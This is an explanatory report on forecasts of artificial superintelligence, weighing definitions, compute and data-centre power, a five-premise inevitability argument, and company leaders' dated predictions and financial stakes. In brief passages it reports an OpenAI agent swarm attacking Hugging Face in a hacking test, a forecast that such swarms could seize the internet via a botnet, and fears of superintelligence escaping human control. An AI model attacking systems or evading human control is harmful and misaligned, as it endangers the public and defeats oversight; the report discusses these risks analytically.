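# Forecasts of artificial superintelligence, and the claim that data centres make it inevitable

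## What do people mean by superintelligence, and by calling it inevitable?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, from physics and programming to planning and persuasion. Several large technology companies say they intend to build it, and they are putting up data centres, halls full of computer chips, on the scale of power stations. Forecasts of ASI's arrival range from next year to past the middle of the century. Some people make the stronger claim that ASI is now inevitable. They argue that the methods already exist and that only chips, power and data centres are missing.

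How plausible that claim is depends a good deal on what "superintelligence" and "inevitable" mean, and people use both words loosely.

### How definitions of superintelligence differ

The idea of superintelligence is much older than the data centres. In May 1964, the British mathematician Irving John Good finished a monograph, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

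Good considered it fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He estimated that hardware to simulate every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron, but doubted that anyone would spend more than about £100 million. Money for hardware was thus already an obstacle in 1964, but Good also held that the designers would first have to understand more about the brain, or about thought, or both.

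Fifty years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), used the word for a mind whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". By this definition, people could still do better than a superintelligence in a few domains, but it would have to be far better than them, not just slightly better, in the rest.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures. Its wording is close to Bostrom's: AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together. The second is a much higher bar, since an AI could outperform the best living chemist without outperforming all chemists working together. Max Tegmark,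 an AI researcher at MIT, used the second meaning when he gave a clear case of superintelligence in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*: an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all eight billion people combined.

Company leaders define the term less carefully. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told investors on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that his company defines superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". This definition doesn't specify a margin, so a system slightly better than people at everything would qualify. In an open letter published the same day, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he said superintelligence was "now in sight" but didn't define it. A year later, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote of a "superintelligent lawyer" and a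 "cybersecurity superintelligence", each confined to one field. He illustrated Meta's "personal superintelligence" with an agent that plans baking recipes for him and his daughter and orders the ingredients, which doesn't require surpassing human intelligence in every way.

Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, goes to the other extreme. According to Reuters' *SoftBank's Son calls talk of a bubble an 'insult to AI'* (2026), he defines ASI as 10,000 times smarter than a human. In 2024, he was comparing it with the most intelligent person on the planet (Fortune, 2024). Neither version has a clear meaning, because intelligence tests rank people against one another and have no unit to multiply by 10,000. The phrase could describe a machine that thinks like an ordinary person at 10,000 times the speed, or 10,000 copies of an ordinary mind, and neither would necessarily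 have an idea beyond the reach of a good scientist.

Son himself does not use the figure consistently. His written message to investors, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (2026), is dated the day of the shareholders' meeting that Reuters covered, but it describes ASI as AI that will "far surpass human intelligence" and gives no multiple. He adds that ASI must operate in harmony with human reason and morality. SoftBank Group (2025) had described ASI more loosely still, as AI that "surpasses the human brain".

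Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the lesser milestone of AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work. Fortune (2025) calls that term vague too, and speakers define it differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in VentureBeat), which already requires more than matching humans. In a 2024 speech reported by AI News, Son used the term for AI up to about ten times as capable as humans. A machine five times as capable as a person at everything would therefore be superintelligence by Zuckerberg's definition but only AGI by Son's.

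ASI has no universally agreed technical threshold, according to an Outlook India article explaining the term after Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". The article's examples show that a machine can do new mathematics and still fall well short of ASI in Bostrom's sense, because breadth is the hard part. The AI company Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised a mathematical bound related to the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Yet current systems still make basic errors in projects with many steps.

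The more demanding a speaker's definition of superintelligence, the further AI still has to advance to meet it, and the more the speaker has to prove to call it inevitable. Evidence that AI will soon beat most lawyers at legal research supports a forecast of Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyer. It gives much weaker support to a forecast of Good's machine, and hardly any to a forecast of a factor of 10,000.

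### Compute, training, inference and gigawatts

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to calculate an output. In training, developers run the model on huge quantities of data, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this a vast number of times on thousands of chips working together, often for weeks or months. Inference is the use of chips to run the finished model, for example to answer someone's question.

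Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training takes a large amount of compute once per model. Each act of inference takes little, but the total grows with the number of users and the time the model spends on each task, and software agents that run around the clock use a great deal. Many chips can do both, so a company with a fixed stock of them has to divide it between building the next model and serving the present one.

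Companies usually state the size of a large data centre as electrical power. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power is a rate, so a data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours of electricity. On the 2025 call, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta expected its Prometheus site to be the world's first cluster of more than 1 GW, and that a second site, Hyperion, could grow to 5 GW over several years. Son's investor message lists a 10 GW data centre in Ohio, with 10 GW of generating plant beside it, and another 5 GW in France. These are planned capacities, which can be far above what a site runs today.

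A gigawatt figure measures the electrical power a data centre uses. How much calculation that power supports depends on the chips, since newer ones do more operations per watt. The figure is an even weaker guide to how capable the resulting AI will be, because better methods let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations, a gain known as algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain. If a company has ten times the chips and its researchers find methods that need a quarter of the calculation, its effective compute grows fortyfold.

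In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg suggests that a self-improving AI could "theoretically" get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt. If he is right, existing data centres might support much more intelligence than they do now, which would seem to support the view that ASI is close. But a better method would still be needed, so the claim that only buildings and power are missing would be wrong.

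### Three senses of "inevitable"

Someone who calls ASI inevitable may mean that it is physically possible. The usual argument starts from the brain. David Chalmers, a philosopher, argues that the brain is a mechanical system, so engineers should in principle be able to reproduce what it does, and that they or their machines could then improve on the copy. Bostrom adds that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at around two billion cycles a second. A mind running on such hardware would at least not have the brain's speed limit. This argument is respectable, but it is a weak basis for a forecast. A road tunnel under the Atlantic is also physically possible, but that doesn't establish when one will be built, or whether one ever will be.

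"Inevitable" can also mean that adding enough compute to roughly the present methods would eventually produce ASI. This is a claim about how learning machines behave, and a person who finds the physics obvious may still reject it. Kunal Sawarkar, a chief data scientist at IBM, comes close to rejecting it in *Meta's superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering*, an article by the IBM staff writer Brodsky. Sawarkar thinks superintelligence is achievable and calls it "a design question", but his list of what it requires includes advances in learning algorithms and long-term memory as well as more efficient computing and sustainable energy.

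"Inevitable" can also mean that nobody will stop superintelligence, which is a prediction about companies, governments and voters. People usually base it on competition. Zuckerberg says that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that does not give them substantial compute to do so will "inherently fall behind". The people who signed the Future of Life Institute's petition evidently think superintelligence can be stopped, since they ask for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

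Using evidence for one of these meanings to support another is a mistake. For example, the fact that the brain is mechanical has no bearing on whether a parliament passes a ban, and a parliament's weakness is not evidence that more chips will produce new scientific ideas.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies AI safety, told Brodsky that progress toward superintelligence is "not aspirational; it is inevitable". He is a critic and meant this as a warning. He said it would hold given enough capital, data and "incentive misalignment", by which he presumably means that companies profit from going ahead whatever the danger to everyone else. He also complained that too few people ask whether the companies should do it. By "inevitable", then, he mostly means that nobody will stop it. He claimed only that progress toward superintelligence is inevitable,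 which is a weaker claim than saying it will arrive, and he did not mention data centres, although capital would pay for them.

Speaking in Tokyo on 14 July 2026, Son described a society of 100 trillion AI agents that make their own decisions, and he announced the end of the age in which humans are the highest form of life on earth. "For better or for worse, it will happen and it can't be stopped," he said, according to AsiaOne's *SoftBank's Son says AI will need $6.4t per year by 2040* (2026). "It" refers to the move from a "human-centric world to an agent-centric world". Son did not name ASI there, but Local 10's *SoftBank Group's CEO says $5 trillion a year needed globally* (2026) quotes him in the same speech calling the world of 2040 "the world of superintelligence".

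He also forecast that AI data centres would need three terawatts of generating power by then, the equivalent of 300 sites like the one in Ohio. Son therefore links data centres to ASI more directly than Yampolskiy does, but he still does not say that building them guarantees it. His investor message names four things that ASI needs: leading AI models, semiconductors, infrastructure and robots. Data centres and power are the core of only one of these. Son also has a financial interest in the subject. SoftBank's investment in OpenAI alone is due to pass $60 billion by the end of 2026, and investors are easier to recruit if they believe that ASI cannot be stopped.

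Neither man makes the full claim that ASI becomes inevitable once the data centres are built. That claim combines statements like theirs, and testing it means listing the conditions that would make it true.

### The argument in five premises

1. ASI is physically possible.
2. Capability keeps rising with compute, as far as ASI.
3. Compute is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage now limits progress, so that more of it alone would speed progress up.
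4. Companies will build the data centres.
5. Nobody will prevent the use of those data centres for this purpose.

Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Premise 2 requires that capability not level off below ASI as compute grows. Premise 3 is about which inputs are scarce. Capability might rise with compute indefinitely, but only if good data and good research ideas grow too. In that case, a company with plenty of chips and no new data would be unable to make further progress.

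Good's intelligence explosion would allow a weaker version of premise 2. Compute would only have to bring AI to the point where AI systems can do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same, rather than all the way to ASI. This process is called recursive self-improvement. The weaker version also assumes that each generation can improve on itself by enough to keep the process going. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Outlook India says that no AI system has yet developed its successor without people and that such a development is not inevitable.

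Besides the absence of a ban, premise 5 requires that somebody keep wanting to devote enough compute to ASI. A data centre can be finished, powered and fully occupied with something else. On the 2025 call, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that the company was seeing very compelling returns from using its AI capacity for advertising and for keeping people on its apps. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg goes further and proposes that AI companies put the significant majority of their computing power toward people's individual goals, and give self-improvement only enough to stay competitive.

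Premise 4 is the condition in the claim that ASI is "inevitable once the data centres are built". A critic who shows that transformers are scarce, that grid connections take years or that investors are losing patience has shown that this condition may be met late. That moves the forecast date but doesn't refute the claim, because the claim sets no date for completing the data centres. To refute it, a critic has to attack one of the other four premises and argue that the data centres could run without producing ASI. Delay can still matter indirectly, because governments might act in the extra years, which bears on premise 5.

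Defenders of the claim also need to say how much data-centre capacity is enough, because otherwise nothing could count against it. If 1 GW failed to produce ASI, they could say it takes 10 GW, and if that failed, Son's three terawatts.

How sure would a person have to be of each premise to speak of inevitability? Take an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and no claim to be estimates. Grant that the companies build the data centres, and give each of the other four premises a probability of 80%, in each case on the assumption that the ones before it are true. The chance that all four hold is then

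0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41,

or about 41%. Someone who finds every step of the argument likely should still think it more likely than not that the argument fails somewhere. To reach 95% overall, which is roughly where the word "inevitable" starts to sound reasonable, the four premises would need to average almost 99% each.

The 41% is the chance that this argument is sound. The chance of ASI could well be higher, because ASI could arrive even if one of the premises is false. If premise 3 is false because ideas are scarcer than chips, for example, somebody may still have the ideas, and ASI could then be built on existing computers.

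## What dates have the leaders of AI companies given?

A person can give a date for ASI without believing it is inevitable, and most of the company leaders who give dates also hedge them. Their forecasts still matter because the inevitability claim sounds stronger if the people closest to the technology agree on when ASI will arrive. They agree less than headlines suggest. Some forecast AGI, one forecasts a quantity of machine thinking, and two give no date.

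The table lists forecasts by eight leaders that were still unresolved in early December 2026. Amodei's and Musk's latest statements contain no date, so the table includes an earlier statement from each that does.

| Speaker | Date of statement | What the speaker predicts | By when | Definition | Probability or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 19 February 2026 | Early versions of "true superintelligence" | "A couple of years", so about early 2028 | Beats executives at running a big company and top scientists at research | "May"; AI has gone from school mathematics to research mathematics |
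| Altman | 19 February 2026 | More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | End of 2028 | No unit given | "Could"; "we could be wrong" |
| Altman | 1 December 2026 | Progress keeps accelerating; the next models will be the smartest thing known | Acceleration through 2027 | None given | The recent pace, which he calls "astonishing" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | One or two more years, so mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Millions of AI copies, each beyond any Nobel Prize winner and far faster than a person | "Likely", if scaling laws continue to hold |
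| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | January 2026 | AI overtakes humanity as a whole | About 2030 or 2031 | Smarter than all of humanity collectively | No numerical probability |
| Musk | 21 November 2026 | Nothing dated; he credits "super intelligence" with a result that already exists | Already here, if taken literally | None given | An AI-assisted mathematical proof |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025 | Superintelligence is "now in sight" | No date | Surpasses human intelligence in every way | AI systems have begun to improve themselves |
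| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | February 2026 | AGI | Possible within five years, so by early 2031 | AGI, not ASI | Doubts that current architectures are enough |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Early 2026 | AI automates all white-collar work | 18 months, so the second half of 2027 | Office work, not ASI | Known here from a headline |
| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank | 2024 | ASI | 2035 | 10,000 times smarter than a human | No probability |
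| Alexandr Wang, Meta | 22 November 2026 | "Superintelligence is arriving" | No date | Greatly surpasses humanity in every field | "Likely"; the same mathematical proof |

### Altman, from "a few thousand days" to 2028

In 2023, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that AI might conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. In September 2024, Altman said that superintelligence could be "a few thousand days" away. If "a few" means two or three, that would be between early 2030 and the end of 2032.

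On 19 February 2026, Altman told the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the world may be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". This date was between two and nearly five years earlier than the one he had given 17 months before. He also said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* reported both statements and called his timeline the most aggressive of any speaker at the summit. "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration," he said, according to CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026).

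The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026) reports Altman as saying that superintelligence, at some point in its development, would do a better job than the chief executives of many companies and better research than the best scientists. This is a demanding standard, but it covers only two kinds of work, whereas Nick Bostrom's definition requires AI to be far ahead of humans in virtually all domains. Because Altman said "at some point", an early version could also count as superintelligence without being able to do either.

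After the speech, Altman gave journalists some of his evidence. An OpenAI model had taken part in First Proof, an event that set research-level mathematics problems with no published proof. He said that it "got seven out of 10" and that AI models had also produced new results in theoretical physics. Such results are good evidence of rapid progress in mathematics and the parts of physics that resemble it, but weak evidence about AI's ability to run a company, where nobody can check an answer line by line and the results of a bad decision may take years to appear.

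Altman's claim about data centres is the odder of the two because it concerns total intellectual capacity, which could come from billions of copies of a mediocre system without any superintelligence. It is also unclear how to measure that total. Forbes India paraphrased the comparison as one with the capacity "residing in human minds", which is presumably what Altman meant, but there is no agreed unit for a mind's capacity or its intelligence. Altman and his critics could therefore look at the same data centres at the end of 2028 and disagree about whether he was right.

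In mid-2026, Altman said that the singularity had begun. The word usually means the moment when machine intelligence overtakes the human brain. Taken literally, his statement meant that superintelligence had arrived or was about to, but his later statements treat it as something that nobody had built yet and that people could decide not to build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

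The next day, Altman spoke in Las Vegas at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business. He predicted that AI progress would keep accelerating through 2027 and that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Since the smartest things humanity knows of are people, this is close to a forecast of superintelligence in OpenAI's next models. But "smartest" could mean best at mathematics, best on an average of many tests, or best at everything.

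### Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Amodei's forecast is the most detailed of the eight. He uses "powerful AI" for roughly what other people call AGI or superintelligence, and describes it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In an early 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he compared this to someone setting down a country of 10 million people, all of them "polymathic Nobel Prize winners in any field".

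A year later, Amodei (2026) asked readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, all of them "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". He added that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans.

The picture specifies a level of skill, a number of copies and a speed. Even at ten times human speed, 50 million such minds would do 500 million person-years of thinking every calendar year. Whether they count as ASI depends mostly on the level of skill. A mind equal to a Nobel winner in many fields would match the best humans in each, whereas one much more capable than any Nobel winner would be close to ASI. Amodei may have been speaking loosely in the interview, but anyone checking his forecast later would need to know which version he made.

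Amodei wrote in the same essay that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". Part of his evidence was a recent finding by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete. It found that Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. His main argument, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, was that if exponential progress continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He said this progress was "not certain" to continue, but pointed to a track record of about a decade.

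Amodei also thought the date could come sooner because AI was already speeding up the work of building AI. He wrote that this loop may be "only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI autonomously builds the next, according to a passage from the essay that Glenn Lockwood copied into his online notes.

In February 2026, Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that progress had gone as he expected, give or take a year or two. He said models had moved from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and were beginning to do doctoral and professional work. He found it "absolutely wild" that people were still arguing about the usual political issues. The comparison with students is a fair summary of the trend, but a model can solve a doctoral student's problem set without being able to do the rest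 of the student's job. Amodei called the frontier "a little bit uneven".

The date has hardly come any closer since January. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country of geniuses was likely if scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate a model's prediction error to the compute, data and parameters that go into it. Amodei describes them more ambitiously, as predicting an exponential rise in general cognitive capability. The near end of his range was therefore one to two years away in both January and June. He wrote in January that he was repeating an interval from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. If so, the interval had not changed in about twenty months.

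His forecast hasn't quite failed, even though its date has moved later, because "as little as" gives the earliest plausible date, which can pass without proving him wrong. His wording has also become firmer, from "could be" in January to "likely" in June, though with a condition attached. A forecast that gets more confident while its date moves later deserves some suspicion, but the fair time to judge this one is the middle of 2028, when the period given in June ends.

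In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He also made a narrower forecast, about hacking, with a shorter deadline. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, or by about September 2027 at the latest, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. An AI system could do this and still be very bad at biology or diplomacy.

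Amodei now writes more about what AI can already do than about what it will do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he wrote that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he does not think AI can yet build its successor without human involvement, but he thinks it may soon be able to. In January, he estimated that this was one to two years away.

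In his autumn essays, he also treats the date as partly a matter of choice. In September, he wanted to slow progress enough to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and in November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. But he still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, so on whether superintelligence will arrive, rather than when, he is much closer to the people who call it inevitable.

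### Wang's "Superintelligence is arriving"

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, began a statement on X on 22 November 2026 with "Superintelligence is arriving" and said that how humanity acts over the next year "will have great consequence". He was referring to the year in which people must act, though some readers took it as a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive.

*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes Wang's argument at length. The argument starts in December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 had begun to do very well on the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. Wang thinks those problems demand more raw intelligence than most engineers and business people need at work. The models lacked context, knowledge of particular fields and the ability to carry out practical tasks. Developers worked on those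 gaps for two years, and the models became good at coding, hacking and acting as general assistants.

On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpoge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Wang considers the hypothesis perhaps the most intellectually demanding problem humanity has devised. If AI can help to solve it, he reasons, a lack of intelligence no longer holds AI back in any field, and the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He argues that AI research is much less demanding, so the models will be intelligent enough to automate it, and will then be "clearly superhuman at improving themselves".

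The proof seems sound. *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, in The Free Press Journal, says that it has passed several important computer checks and that *Scientific American* has reported that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. Raj wrote on 23 November that mathematicians were still checking it. Outlook India, writing about the same post, still called the hypothesis unsolved and mentioned only the improved bound, a much smaller result.

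The step from the proof to everything else is weaker, because Wang assumes that difficulty is a single scale and that whoever can do the hardest thing can do all the easier ones. A great mathematician may be a poor negotiator, and there is little reason to expect AI to be different. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and the work needs no laboratory. "Experimentation" also covers a lot. A drug trial takes years however clever its designer is, and a researcher with a new idea for training AI has to run it on scarce chips to test it. If experiments are what is missing, the final stage could be the slow one.

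Wang then criticised his own industry for "a particular form of lazy thinking", the idea that ASI is inevitable and that the only problem left is to make it safe. This is compatible with his statement a few paragraphs earlier that "Superintelligence is arriving". He thinks the scientific and technical problems of making AI more capable are probably solved, so he accepts most of the technical case for ASI, but he rejects the idea that nobody has a choice. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces his follow-up from the next day, in which he wrote that other laboratories' leaders had said much of the same, and "What I *am* saying is this path is not inevitable."

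It is less clear which path he would prefer. He finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him. He wants the whole industry to depart from its "default path", which might mean building no such machine, building a weaker one, or building the same one more slowly. But his post does show that a person can run a superintelligence laboratory, believe that the technical obstacles are nearly gone, and still call the claim of inevitability lazy.

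### Musk, Zuckerberg, Hassabis, Suleyman and Son

In his latest statement, Elon Musk gave no date because he treated superintelligence as already here. He posted on 21 November that the Riemann proof was "yet another mind-blowing thing achieved by super intelligence". He didn't define the term, and a casual post is a weak basis for a forecast. In February, Salkunrakentaja's *Sam Altman ennustaa superälyä vuoteen 2028 mennessä* (2026), a Finnish article on the New Delhi summit, described Musk's timelines as even more optimistic than Amodei's estimate that AI would surpass humans at almost everything by 2027. In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Musk had said that AI would be smarter than all of humanity collectively by about 2030 or 2031. That is later than Amodei's date, but surpassing all of humanity together is a much harder test, one that matches Tegmark's clear case of superintelligence.

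Zuckerberg has been vaguer than his chief AI officer. In a July 2025 letter, reprinted in SVDaily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025), he wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. He gave no date for the arrival of superintelligence. He called the rest of this decade the likely "decisive period" for whether it will be used as a tool for individuals or as a replacement for large parts of society.

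Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimated in New Delhi that AGI could arrive within five years, according to Salkunrakentaja. Hindustan Times reports that he also questioned there whether current architectures, the basic designs of today's models, can reach AGI at all, as did the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The two statements are consistent if Hassabis expects researchers to invent what is missing within those five years. His forecast is nearly as early as some of the others, but on that reading it doesn't support the idea that only data centres are missing. If he is right, running today's designs in enormous data centres might produce neither AGI nor ASI.

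Suleyman leads Microsoft AI, and his shortest deadline is about jobs. He gave it 18 months before AI automates all white-collar work, according to a Fortune headline that appeared beside Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Headlines tend to drop qualifications, and Suleyman may well have included some. Even taken literally, the forecast describes AI that can do ordinary office jobs, which is closer to AGI than to ASI.

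He does use the word "superintelligence", but for something more limited. Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under him in 2025 to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reported. According to the company's blog post, such systems "tend towards the domain specific" and work within limits. A system that vastly outperforms doctors at diagnosis but can do little else would qualify, though it wouldn't be ASI in Bostrom's sense. Microsoft could therefore reach its goal without anyone having built ASI.

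Son's date of 2035 is the latest of the eight, and it is for an AI 10,000 times smarter than humans, an extravagant multiple. He also spoke in Tokyo of a superintelligent world by 2040, but he hasn't necessarily pushed his date back, since such a world would take some years to build after the first superintelligence appeared.

### What the forecasts have in common

Most of the eight reason that AI has improved quickly, will probably keep doing so, and will therefore soon pass some level. This is a sensible way to forecast, and people who doubted it over the past decade have often been wrong. But each forecast depends on the trend continuing, as Amodei acknowledges with "if" and Altman with "on our current trajectory". Anyone who turns such a forecast into a claim of inevitability leaves out this condition, which is the part that needs evidence.

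The speakers rarely give probabilities. They say "may", "could" and "likely", and a reader can take "may" to mean anything from 5% to 60%. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by early 2028, Altman can truthfully say he claimed only that it may be a couple of years away. He could hardly say that if he had given a probability of 80%. The headline version of Suleyman's forecast is the easiest to check, because by the end of 2027 it will be obvious whether offices still employ people. Son gives a date for his multiple, but the multiple can't be tested, and Wang gives no date for the arrival he predicts.

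The eight forecasts are also not independent evidence. The speakers lead competing companies, watch the same benchmarks and react to the same news. Musk and Wang cited the same proof within two days of each other. If the trend they all rely on changes, all eight forecasts will be wrong.

Altman's and Amodei's forecasts look alike, and commentators often quote them together, so it is worth checking how far they coincide. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that intellectual capacity is just the number of minds multiplied by their speed. The world has about eight billion people. Amodei's 50 million geniuses would equal them at

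8,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 160

times human speed. At ten times human speed, they would come to only a sixteenth of humanity's total, and Altman's end-2028 claim would be false even though Amodei had been right about everything else. At several hundred times, both would be right. The reverse is possible too. A few hundred billion copies of a dull but competent clerk would satisfy Altman's claim and wouldn't contain a single genius.

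The forecasts that come closest to describing ASI in the strict sense are therefore those of Amodei, Musk, Son and Wang. Amodei's runs to mid-2028, Musk's to 2030 or 2031 and Son's to 2035, a spread of about seven years. Wang gives no year.

### What the speakers stand to gain

All eight lead companies, or parts of companies, that gain if investors and customers believe in rapid progress. Amodei's interest is now the easiest to quantify. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, raising $81.3 billion, and the shares closed their first day at about $97. A private share sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised another $26 billion.

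Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the seven also sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. At $83 each, those shares were worth about $1.9 billion.

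OpenAI is still private and may list as early as 2027. The Paypers reports that OpenAI is seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, excluding the new money. It needs investment to cover its losses. In February, Salkunrakentaja cited company projections of a loss of about $14 billion for 2026 alone, and a forecast of up to $143 billion in total losses before OpenAI turns a profit. Investors are more likely to fund losses on that scale if they expect them to lead to superintelligence. Altman also had a commercial interest when he spoke in New Delhi. The day before his speech, OpenAI had announced a partnership with India's Tata Group to build data centres, starting at 100 megawatts and growing to a gigawatt.

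Son's main exposure is to OpenAI, where SoftBank's investment is due to pass $60 billion by the end of 2026. Musk's SpaceX, which has absorbed his AI company xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June. Zuckerberg founded and controls Meta, which employs Wang. Hassabis works for Google and Suleyman for Microsoft. Both companies bought Anthropic shares in the private sale, so they also profit from a rival's success.

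None of this shows that the forecasts are wrong. In 2007, 14 years before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei told a friend that the singularity would arrive by 2040, according to the New York Times, as relayed in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. If so, money can't explain where his belief came from. It might help explain why the date he gives is now nearer, but so might nineteen years of progress in AI.

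Not all of the leaders' interests favour hype. Amodei asks for limits on his own industry, and Anthropic is now answerable to shareholders who may not want them. According to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*, the company's prospectus warns that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. Amodei's critics reply that talk of dangerous, godlike machines is good advertising, and that established companies can afford to comply with rules that would put a smaller competitor out of business. Both sides have a point, so the leaders' motives are a poor guide to whether their forecasts are accurate.

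How the companies spend their own money may be a better guide than the dates their leaders give. By November, Anthropic had committed to about $901 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027, and payments on much of the rest run as late as 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

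A week before the listing, Amodei told investors that compute was Anthropic's "deepest business dilemma", because the company has to order capacity a year or two ahead without knowing how much revenue the technology will bring in. If it buys too much, he said, "you can financially overextend yourself" (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*). His doubt was about revenue, and he may be as confident as ever about the technology. But in June he also put the country of geniuses one or two years away, and he is not buying chips as though he could count on income from it.

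## What do researchers, surveys and forecasting models say?

AI researchers and professional forecasters mostly expect advanced AI later than company leaders do. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on surveys of AI experts, the median expert on one standing panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. Most of these researchers and forecasters have a smaller financial stake in their answers than a chief executive does, although some work for the same companies. They also answer questions whose wording is published, so readers can check what each date refers to.

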